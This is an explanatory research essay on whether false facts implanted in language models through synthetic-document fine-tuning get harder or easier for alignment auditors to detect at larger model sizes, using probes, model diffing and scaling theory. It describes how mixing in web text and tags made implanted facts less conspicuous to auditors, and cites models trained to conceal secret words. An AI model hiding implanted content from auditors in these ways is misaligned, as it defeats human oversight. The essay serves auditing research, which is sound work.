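# Does implanted content become harder or easier to find in larger language models? Dilution against cleaner representations

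## What auditors look for, and two predictions about larger models

A language model acquires its knowledge and habits by training on very large collections of text. Its developers do not write those habits down, so they cannot look up what the model has learned. Alignment auditing means examining a model for hidden or unintended behavior, usually before release. An auditor might discover that a model flatters its users, quietly favors one country's interests, or treats a false statement as true.

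Auditing methods are hard to test on ordinary models. If an auditor reports nothing wrong, the model may be fine or the method may have failed, and nobody knows the right answer to check against. So researchers deliberately train a particular fact or behavior (the implanted content) into a model, give the model to an auditor who does not know what they implanted, and score the auditor's report. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms in *AuditBench*.

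The documented behaviors that auditors are scored against need checking. Before auditing thirteen AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether they showed their documented behavior. To pass, a model had to show the behavior in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the unmodified model's rate had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little.

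Most model organisms have between about 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The systems that auditors ultimately care about are larger. Whether a result carries over to them depends on how model size affects implanted content, and there are reasonable arguments both that the content becomes harder to find in larger models and that it becomes easier.

### A cake at 450°F

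Recipes usually call for baking a cake at about 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to treat 450°F as the standard temperature. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true, including its background and consequences. Another language model then lists types of document that could exist in that world, generates ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. These include news articles, textbook passages and scripts. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the documents simply assume that the fact is true.

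For their main runs, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, or about 20 million tokens in total. When they used more distinct prompts to generate the same number of documents, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the fact much more in tasks that involved it indirectly.

The next step is fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished model on new data. Researchers rarely adjust every parameter. They more often use a LoRA adapter, which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the correction can change. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. A rank-1 adapter did much worse after one pass through the documents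 but achieved strong results after ten.

Two other parts of their training method matter directly for auditing. They mixed the cake documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the training objective. The model learns to mention hot ovens after the tag and becomes less likely to mention them elsewhere.

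### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send text to the model and read the reply. With the cake model, the auditor could ask for a recipe or force the reply to begin with chosen words. White-box access also lets the auditor read or alter the model's internal numbers.

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, it passes a vector of numbers, called activations, up the stack. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

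Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. A linear probe is trained on labeled examples to find such a direction. Given an activation vector h, the probe computes a score w·h + b, and training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score is positive for one label and negative for the other. Separability is how well the probe distinguishes the two labels on examples outside the training set. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), for instance, measured it in a 6.9-billion-parameter model as the accuracy of a probe that classified whether the surrounding text was true.

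In model diffing, the auditor runs the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other, on the theory that the difference reflects the fine-tuning. This method needs no labels, but it requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Model organisms stay small in large part because white-box work requires the model's weights, and companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest systems private. Slocum and colleagues did implant facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but the company's fine-tuning service didn't allow training on plain documents, so they had to write synthetic conversations instead. Without the weights, they could test only how the models behaved.

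The other reason is cost. Forty thousand cake documents cost the same to write whatever the size of the model trained on them, but larger models are more expensive to train and run. To save computing, Slocum and colleagues switched from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one when they implanted forty facts in a single model. Some auditing tools also need a lot of computing. Anthropic (2024) noted this about training sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into recognizable features, on larger models.

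The test models fall in the same size range. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and AuditBench uses models of 14 and 70 billion. Newer model organisms are not much different in size. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, starts from a 27-billion-parameter model.

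### The two expectations

The dilution prediction is that implanted content gets harder to find as models grow, because it takes up a smaller share of the model. The researchers write the same cake documents whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion, but the larger model contains much more other content.

One way to test the dilution expectation is to train several sizes of one model family on the same cake documents, adjusting the training until all of them recommend 450°F equally often, so that implantation strength is the same throughout. Auditors who don't know that cakes are involved then examine each model. If the expectation is right, they will succeed less often on the larger models; a level or rising success rate would show that it is wrong.

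Under the cleaner-representation expectation, auditors in the same experiment should instead find the implanted fact more often as models get larger. Larger models represent concepts more linearly and separably, so the fact should stand out more from its surroundings. A level or falling success rate would count against this expectation.

Nobody seems to have published the dilution expectation in quite this form, but a related one is common. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable, refers to a "prevailing expectation that larger models are harder to interpret". According to the post, the reasoning is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions, and that a larger network stores even more. This concern about crowding applies to everything a model has learned, while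 the dilution expectation is only about one late addition and how small a share of that learning it makes up.

An online exchange, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, raises the possibility that the effect of model size changes direction. One participant observed that language models with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. The other replied that this fits a valley, in which very small models are simple enough to follow, bigger ones are confusing, and the abstractions become crisp again once models are capable enough. If so, an experiment on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters could find either trend, depending on which part of the valley it covered.

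Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, come closest to stating the expectation that larger models have cleaner representations. They trained linear probes to tell prompts about positive emotions from prompts about negative ones. In models more than 2,000 dimensions wide, the probes did markedly better on emotions they had not been trained on. They took this as evidence that a model needs a large enough activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. But models learn about emotion from enormous amounts of ordinary text, and a fact learned from a few thousand synthetic documents may behave differently.

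Guide Labs also found cleaner separation of concepts in larger models. But it trained its models on data annotated with more than 33,000 concepts, with an objective that rewarded keeping representations apart, so the finding is weak evidence about models trained in the usual way. Size may also make little difference. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine image models and found no effect of model size or dataset size on how easily people could interpret them.

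None of these works tests implanted content, and no published study appears to set the two expectations against each other.

### What "finding" the cake fact means

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "find", which covers at least three questions about the cake model.

Auditors check, among other things, how firmly a model holds the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that has merely memorized a sentence about 450°F should do badly on the budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They also tried to argue the model out of the fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained to accept facts stated in their instructions abandoned them under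 sustained pushback more readily than models that had learned the same kind of fact through SDF.

Testing separability is different because the tester already knows about the cake. The tester writes and labels statements containing 450°F and statements containing 350°F, then checks whether a linear probe can tell them apart. The choice of labels matters because a probe that distinguishes baking text from other text will probably work even on a model that nobody has tampered with. A probe for truth can show whether the model now represents 450°F the way it represents true statements. Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test, training a probe on many facts to pick out the false ones and then trying it on a fact left out of its training. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

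None of that helps an auditor who has no reason to think of cake. Conspicuousness is how readily someone with no hypothesis notices the content. The content is conspicuous if the model mentions oven temperatures when asked about something else, or if culinary words turn up in its activations on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found such words when they applied their diffing method, the Activation Difference Lens, to a cake model with 1 billion parameters. Under their grading scheme, an auditor earned only 2 points out of 5 for identifying the topic and had to name specific claims, such as the 450°F figure, to score higher.

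The answers to these questions can differ within the same model. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, recall that Slocum first implanted false facts by training on synthetic documents alone. The models learned the facts but brought them up in conversations that were barely related, which made the models too easy to audit. Adding generic text to the training data made the facts less prominent, though the new models still asserted them. Slocum and colleagues later measured this effect, which they called salience, and found that the web pages and the tag together reduced it substantially with little loss of belief. A cake model made this way will still set the smart oven to 450°F, and a probe with the right labels may well detect the fact, but an auditor could chat with the model for an afternoon without the fact coming up.

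A model can also be conspicuous without holding the false fact. Slocum and colleagues counted any mention of the implanted subject, whichever version of the facts the model gave, so a model that kept returning to oven temperatures while recommending 350°F would stand out. They also told each model that it had recently been fine-tuned on some information and asked what the information was. The models named the implanted subject about as often when the researchers called the information true as when they called it false. This suggests that the models named the subject mostly because it was prominent, and much less because they detected something wrong with the fact.

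An implanted fact can also be conspicuous because of how the synthetic documents are worded. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often got it to state the implanted fact, and Slocum and colleagues traced this to the documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. An auditor who finds a fact this way learns more about the documents than about how a model of a given size stores a fact.

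The two expectations therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for cleaner representations is about how well content can be separated, while dilution is most plausible as a claim about how easily it is noticed. A 70-billion-parameter model could represent the cake fact along a very clean direction, but among many other clean directions an auditor would have no reason to check that one. The result on emotions does not show that an auditor without labels will notice something just because a probe with labels can separate it. The argument for dilution is also incomplete, since a small share of a model's parameters can still have a large effect on what the model writes.

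Implantation strength complicates any comparison across model sizes. If the larger model learns the cake fact more firmly from the same documents, auditors may find it more often for that reason alone, and the higher success rate would look like evidence for cleaner representations.

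## Theory: what shrinks as a model grows, and what does not

The dilution expectation assumes that the cake fact takes up a smaller share of a larger model. This could be a share of the model's weights, of the size of its activations, or of the list of things an auditor has to check, and whether the fact becomes harder to find depends on which one is meant. All three shares shrink as models grow, at least under simple assumptions, but a smaller share doesn't always mean a weaker signal.

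The figures below are illustrations calculated from simple formulas, not measurements. Most compare widths of 2,048 and 8,192, which are typical of open models with about 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### Share of the weights

A square weight matrix of width d holds d² numbers. A rank-r LoRA adapter for that matrix has two matrices of dr numbers each, so its size is a fraction 2r/d of the original. At the cake models' usual rank of 64, that fraction is 6.3% at width 2,048, 2.5% at width 5,120 and 1.6% at width 8,192.

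Real models also contain rectangular matrices, which lower these figures somewhat. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, lists 700 million trainable parameters for a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B. That is about 9% of the model, compared with the 12.5% given by the formula.

The share falls only because the original matrix grows faster than the adapter. The adapter also grows, so a wider model has more room for the cake fact. The adapter is unlikely to run out of room anyway. By the rules of thumb that Thinking Machines uses, a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing a training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. The 20 million tokens of cake documents would then need at most about 20 million bits, while a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 350 million. Judging by experiments on poisoned training data,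 a larger model may also not need many more documents to learn the fact.

The number of weights that training can change also does not show how much they change or what the change does. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), fine-tuning shifted the weights of two 120-billion-parameter models by a similar relative amount, about 3 parts in 100,000, but one model improved more on benchmarks than the other. The two models used different number formats. In the model with the finer format, 43% of the change was in components that process every token. In the other model, those components did not change because the coarser format could not represent such small changes there.

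A tiny change in weights can have a large effect. If a matrix W has entries of about 1/√d and an activation vector h has d entries of about 1, the outputs Wh are also about 1. Now suppose we add the rank-1 change ahᵀ/d to W, where a is another vector with entries of about 1. The entries of this change are only about 1/d, but it adds a(h·h)/d to the outputs. Because h·h is about d, this is about a, so every output moves by roughly its original size.

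But each entry of the change is only about 1/d, which is √d times smaller than the entries of W. The weights therefore change by 2.2% at width 2,048 and by 1.1% at width 8,192, with the same effect on the output. The wider matrix needs a smaller change to each weight because more small contributions add up in the same direction.

### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few trainable parameters fine-tuning needs. They froze a pretrained model's weights θ₀ and computed new weights as θ₀ + Pz, where P is a fixed random projection and z is a short list of numbers. Training changed only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

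On a paraphrase recognition task, the estimate was 896 numbers for RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, and 207 for the larger RoBERTa-Large. The estimate also tended to fall with size across a range of pretrained models. But those models differed in how they were trained as well as in size, because pretraining one kind of model at many sizes was too expensive. In one comparison, which used a simpler version of the method on the paraphrase task, the estimate was higher for BERT-Large (2,493) than for BERT-Base (1,861).

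Those models had at most roughly a few hundred million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a similar trend in models with billions. Their adapter trains only a few coefficients, which multiply fixed random matrices and are shared across layers. Training 13 coefficients with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 76% to 91% on a set of math word problems. Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer coefficients, in absolute terms, to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. Averaged over six math benchmarks, training 16 coefficients gave the 3-billion-parameter model 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66%.

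Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, then showed that researchers can train an adapter with so few numbers without using gradients. They scored each setting of the adapter on math problems and used a statistical model to choose the next one. With one to four trainable numbers, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning on most of the ten models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

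The math results may not show that a false fact also needs less of a model as the model grows, because they may depend on what the models already knew. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that training changed only the style of their answers, for example by making them longer. A model that has read thousands of ordinary recipes does not already believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F. SDF is also a form of supervised training, which in the same experiments needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

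Training only a few numbers can also change most of a model's weights, because each entry of z in θ₀ + Pz moves weights throughout the model. An auditor who compared the weights before and after training would find small changes almost everywhere, all of them combinations of a few patterns. Those shared patterns could make the changes easier to recognize, so a lower intrinsic dimension does not clearly favor either expectation.

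### Share of the activations

Most white-box methods read activations, so the size of the activations may matter more to an auditor than the number of weights. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, measure the typical size of a vector's entries by dividing the vector's length by the square root of the width. If the typical entry stays at about 1 as models get wider, the length of an activation vector grows as the square root of the width, from about 45 at width 2,048 to 72 at 5,120 and 91 at 8,192.

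Suppose that training on the cake documents moves the vector by a fixed distance of 10. The shift is 22% of the vector's length at the smallest of these widths, 14% at the middle one and 11% at the largest. This is probably the most natural reading of the dilution expectation, because the cake fact contributes the same amount while the vector gets longer.

In practice, activation lengths vary considerably between models and token positions, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They therefore rescale every vector to length √d before comparing models. Their measure of activation shift takes the mean squared difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same token, and divides it by the variance of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A value of 0 means fine-tuning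 changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another.

The illustration's weak point is its assumption that fine-tuning moves the activation a fixed distance. If fine-tuning instead moved every entry by a fixed amount, the length of the shift would also grow as √d, and its share of the activation would be the same at every width.

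### Telling a shift from scatter

A shift that is small compared with the activations can still be easy to detect, because the auditor can average over many texts. The Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages activation differences over 10,000 samples of web text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

We can write the difference between the two models' activations on text i as s + eᵢ, where s is a shift that is the same for every text and eᵢ is scatter that varies from text to text, independently in each dimension, with standard deviation σ. Averaging over n texts leaves s unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the scatter in each dimension to σ/√n.

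The error left in the average depends on whether the auditor measures it along one known direction or across the whole vector. Along one known direction, only the scatter in that direction counts, so the error is σ/√n at any width. The whole error vector has d such components, whose squares add up to dσ²/n, so its length is σ√(d/n). With σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the error along a known direction is 0.01 at every width, while the length of the whole error vector is 0.45 at width 2,048 and 0.91 at width 8,192.

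If the shift has length 1, the overall error in the wider model is almost as long. The average points about 42 degrees away from the true shift, compared with 24 degrees in the narrower model. However, the error is spread over thousands of dimensions, so only about 0.01 of it falls along any particular direction that the auditor might test, such as a direction for ovens. If the shift lies along that direction, it contributes 1, a hundred times as much. An auditor would need four times as many texts, or 40,000, to make the whole average as accurate at width 8,192 as at width 2,048, which is still a manageable number.

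Real scatter may be much larger in some directions than in others, and if the shift lies along a high-scatter direction, the auditor needs more texts. Averaging also doesn't remove other constant shifts. If all the cake documents read like textbook passages, the training may shift the model toward textbook prose on every text, and more averaging will make that shift clearer too.

The source of the scatter also depends on whether the auditor has the original model. In model diffing, both models read the same text, so both the shift and the scatter come from fine-tuning. If the larger model's activations move half as far, the scatter may halve too, leaving the shift just as easy to detect. An auditor without the original model has to distinguish the shift from the ordinary variation between texts, which does not shrink with it. A shift that makes up a smaller share of the activations is therefore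 a bigger problem for this auditor.

All this assumes that cake training shifts the model's activations on texts that have nothing to do with cake. When the rank-1 change ahᵀ/d is applied to an unrelated activation vector g of the same length as h, it produces the vector a multiplied by the cosine of the angle between h and g. For two random vectors, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.022 at width 2,048 and 0.011 at width 8,192, so the training would barely shift activations on unrelated text, and would shift them less in the wider model.

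Unlike random vectors, activations in a real model share components whatever the text is about, which can keep the cosine well above these values at any width. But if larger models separate topics more cleanly, the cosine between baking text and other text could fall. Cleaner representations would then make the cake fact easier for a labeled probe to separate and harder for an auditor to notice on unrelated text.

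### Share of the search

An auditor who doesn't know about the cake cannot test only the right direction. Suppose the auditor measures how much each of m candidate features changed, perhaps using features from a sparse autoencoder. If none of them really changed, each measurement is random error, and the chance that any given measurement exceeds t standard errors falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Setting m times that chance equal to 1 gives t = √(2 ln m), which is about the largest value to expect by luck.

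This threshold rises slowly, from 4.3 for ten thousand features to 5.3 for a million. In the averaging example, the shift was a hundred standard errors along its own direction, so it would easily rank first on either list.

If the auditor keeps the threshold fixed, false alarms grow in proportion to the number of features tested. With a cutoff of 4 standard errors, chance alone produces about 0.3 false alarms among ten thousand features and about 32 among a million. Raising the cutoff to 5 brings the number for a million features back to about 0.3. The stricter cutoff matters only when the signal is weak. A feature that changed by 4.5 standard errors would probably top the shorter list, but about three features would rank above it by chance on the longer one.

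Statistical thresholds are only part of the difficulty, because somebody also has to read the results. Examining every feature would take an auditor a hundred times as much work with the longer list, but ranking the features and reading only the top twenty takes the same amount of work with either list, as long as the cake feature is among those twenty.

Training on the cake documents causes real changes in how a model handles recipes, units of temperature and formal prose. If a larger model divides these subjects into finer features, the auditor may find hundreds of real changes ranked above the one that reveals the 450°F claim. The formula for chance false alarms does not cover this problem, which may be the best argument for dilution. The strength of that argument depends on how models of different sizes represent concepts.

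### Does the shift itself shrink?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied what happens to a network's activations during training as its width goes to infinity. The result differs between two main cases.

In a network with one hidden layer of d units, the output is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its output weight. In the kernel limit, also called the lazy limit, the output weights are about 1/√d in size. The training signal reaches each unit through its output weight, so each unit's activation changes by only about 1/√d. That changes the unit's contribution to the output by about (1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1/d. The changes from all d units have the same sign and add up to about 1, so the network learns even though each unit's activation barely changes.

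In the feature-learning limit, the output weights are smaller, about 1/d, and the hidden weights receive correspondingly larger updates. Each activation changes by about 1 regardless of the network's width, and the output again changes by d × (1/d) × 1 = 1.

Yang and Hu considered a broad family of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. They proved that every rule that keeps training stable and lets it change the output leads to exactly one of these two limits. The standard network setup leads to the kernel limit because its learning rate has to fall as 1/width to keep the outputs from growing without bound. They proposed another rule, the maximal update parametrization, which keeps feature learning as strong as possible.

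The fixed-length shift comes from the kernel limit. If each of d entries moves by 1/√d, the whole vector moves by √d × 1/√d = 1, while the vector's length grows as √d. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the shift's size relative to the activation. In the feature-learning limit, the shift and the activations both grow as √d, so the shift's relative size does not change.

Even in the kernel limit, a linear probe might work just as well as the model grows. The shift in activations keeps its length, and the ordinary variation along any one direction also stays the same size if the entries of the activations vary independently. Someone inspecting individual neurons, however, would see each one move less and less. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) makes the related argument that a network in the lazy regime can still have meaningful features that evolve during training, even though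 its individual neurons barely move.

It's less clear which limit describes fine-tuning a language model. Yang and Hu proved their theorems for simple layered networks that start from random weights and train for a fixed number of steps. In the kernel limit, pretraining gives no advantage for later fine-tuning, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this result to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the kind developers normally use for language models. Pretraining does help language models, so the kernel limit cannot fully describe pretraining. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and usually moves them very little, so the kernel limit might still describe fine-tuning.

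Evidence is mixed on whether the linear approximation behind the kernel limit holds during fine-tuning. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which it worked for pretrained language models. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), the approximation does not always hold, but researchers can make it hold by penalizing distance from the pretrained model.

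*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the regime of a very wide network depends on how its width, initial weights and learning rate relate to one another, not on width alone. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the two regimes, where a network's position depends on the scale of its initial weights. A cake model could therefore lie anywhere on this continuum, and two sizes of the same model could lie at different points.

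### What the learning rate does to the shift

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is the part of this that researchers control when they make a model organism. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out which rates keep the change in activations constant as width and rank increase.

LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If the adapter's output is divided by its rank, as is common, each step then changes the activations by an amount that scales as the larger of η and η²d, where η is the learning rate. To keep this change constant as d grows, η has to fall as 1/√d. If training instead starts with zeros in A and random numbers in B, and the output isn't divided by the rank, η has to fall as 1/d, as it does in full fine-tuning.

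The table shows what the formula for the usual starting point implies when width quadruples from 2,048 to 8,192, assuming the term that dominates in wide models already dominates at these widths. The last two rows use the best learning rates as estimated in *SL hyperparams* by Thinking Machines, the company behind the LoRA study. These rates are proportional to width^−0.781 for Llama models and width^−0.0775 for Qwen models.

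| How the learning rate depends on width (illustration) | Learning rate at 8,192, relative to 2,048 | Change in activations per step, relative to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every width | 1 | 4 |
| Falls as 1/√width | 0.5 | 1 |
| Falls as 1/width | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate for Llama | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Estimate for Qwen | 0.90 | 3.2 |

By this formula, a research group that followed these recommendations would shift the wider Llama model's activations about half as far per step as the narrower one's, but the wider Qwen model's about three times as far as the narrower one's. The Llama results would seem to confirm the expectation of dilution and the Qwen results to refute it, but the learning rate would have caused both.

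These figures are rough because the formula assumes very wide networks, a single trainable layer and a simplified optimizer, and it leaves out the number of steps. If the best learning rate falls as 1/√d for LoRA and as 1/d for full fine-tuning, the ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate should double from width 2,048 to width 8,192. But Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found a ratio of about 10 regardless of width. The theory did well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but those mostly varied rank, so its predictions about width have been tested less.

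A single learning rate might suit one model size better than another, and the better-suited model would then learn the cake fact more firmly. *Learning Rate Matters* found something similar when comparing LoRA with nine of its variants. The methods worked best at different learning rates, and when each was tuned, their best results were within 1 to 2% of each other. Anyone comparing model sizes probably has to tune the rate for each size and then measure how far the activations moved.

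### What researchers have measured so far

Some recent studies have measured how much fine-tuning changes models of different sizes, though none isolates the effect of width. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They compared the models' attention patterns before and after training. These patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

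Attention patterns changed far more in the smaller models. The average divergence was roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues relate this to the work on intrinsic dimension, suggesting that larger models have more reusable features and so need less change. But the two Llama models belong to different generations, and most auditing methods read the residual stream rather than attention patterns.

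They also found that the layers that changed most were largely not the ones that mattered most for the task. As in the 120-billion-parameter example, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so an auditor who goes straight to the layer that changed most may miss the part of the model that produces the behavior.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) suggests that size has the opposite effect. It traced the circuits, or sets of connected components, that three models used for addition and subtraction. During fine-tuning, the circuit changed most in the largest model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, while the others had 1.4 and 2.7 billion. The models also came from different families, so size may not be the reason.

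The experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues comes closer to testing the two expectations, because it uses the same implanted content at every size. For each of four models, with 7, 12, 27 and 70 billion parameters, they had 20 fine-tuned versions, each trained to conceal a different secret word. They also had a tool for each original model that describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from the description. The tools worked nearly as well on the fine-tuned versions, except at 70 billion parameters, where the reconstructions got noticeably worse. If that happened because fine-tuning moved the activations further, it would be evidence against the idea that the shift shrinks as models grow. But the four models come from three families, and the tool for the largest one may be less robust.

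## How models of different sizes represent concepts they learned naturally

The expectation that larger models have cleaner representations is based on experiments with concepts that models learn from ordinary text, such as truth and emotion. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argued for this in the case of truth by comparing versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Later studies covered other concepts and model families. Two found that probes work better on larger models, but another found no clear improvement above 1 billion parameters, which is about the size of the smallest model organisms.

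### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short statements that the models would very probably recognize as true or false. Each set follows a template, such as naming a city and its country, translating a Spanish word, or saying which of two numbers is larger. Some sets negate the statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also borrowed three less tidy sets of statements about companies, common claims and general facts.

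Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. They suggest that small models represent surface features and that larger ones represent more general ideas, perhaps including truth.

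Marks and Tegmark wrote each set so that little besides truth varied, so these plots don't show that truth is conspicuous in the largest model in general, even though the method needs no labels. In ordinary web text, topic, language and style vary too, and truth would probably not be among the main directions.

Next they trained linear probes on one or two sets of statements and tested them on the others. The probes transferred better in the larger models. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every type of probe trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

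A probe like this might be detecting likely text instead of true text. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest model gave the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings of ordinary text. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, which suggests that the truth probes were using more than likelihood.

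Larger models have also learned more facts, which creates the same difficulty as implantation strength does for the cake fact. Marks and Tegmark used only easy facts for this reason, but they did not match the three models on how many of these facts each had learned. Having learned more of them could therefore account for some of the larger models' better transfer.

### Whether the models use the direction

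A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark asked the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false. They added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it processed a false statement, and subtracted it for a true one. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

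They found the directions in several ways, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Another method, difference of means, is simpler and subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
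| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

The larger model looked far better with logistic regression, but difference of means on the city statements gave a direction that worked at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. The smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, therefore had a direction for truth that affected its answers, and logistic regression mostly missed it. For number comparisons, the larger model did better with both methods.

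Marks and Tegmark suggest a reason why logistic regression can miss the direction a model uses for truth. If the direction for another concept overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its probe to cancel the interference, and the tilted probe can still classify well. Less overlap in the larger model would explain why logistic regression improved, and it would be a good example of a cleaner representation. However, Marks and Tegmark did not measure the overlap at each size. Extra width alone would not reduce it much, since the typical cosine between two random directions is 0.014 at the smaller model's width and 0.011 at the larger model's.

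The location of the information can also change with model size. In the two smaller models, information about a whole statement collected at the punctuation mark that ends it. In the largest model, this happened for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. A tester who reads the same token in every model could therefore underestimate how well the largest one represents the information.

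### What a probe can fit by chance

Probes can also appear to improve with width when there is no concept to find. If three points on a sheet of paper don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate them for all eight ways of sorting them into two groups. With four points, a straight line can do this for at most 14 of the 16 ways.

Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (that is, without special alignments such as three points in a row). The number of labelings that a linear probe with an offset can reproduce perfectly is

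2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N is no more than d + 1, this equals 2^N, which is every possible labeling. A probe can therefore split 200 labeled statements perfectly in a model 2,048 dimensions wide even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

The share of labelings that a linear probe can fit drops to one half when N reaches 2(d + 1), which is 4,098 points at width 2,048 and 16,386 at width 8,192. If a tester labels 10,000 statements at random, a linear probe will almost never separate them in the narrower model and almost always will in the wider one. Accuracy on the training statements alone would therefore suggest that the wider model represents the concept more cleanly, even though the labels are random and don't correspond to any concept.

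This problem applies to the LLaMA-2 experiments. The probes for both kinds of number comparison were trained on about 3,170 statements, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of even the smallest of the three models. Unless the activations fill only a small part of that space, a probe could have fitted any labels in all three models.

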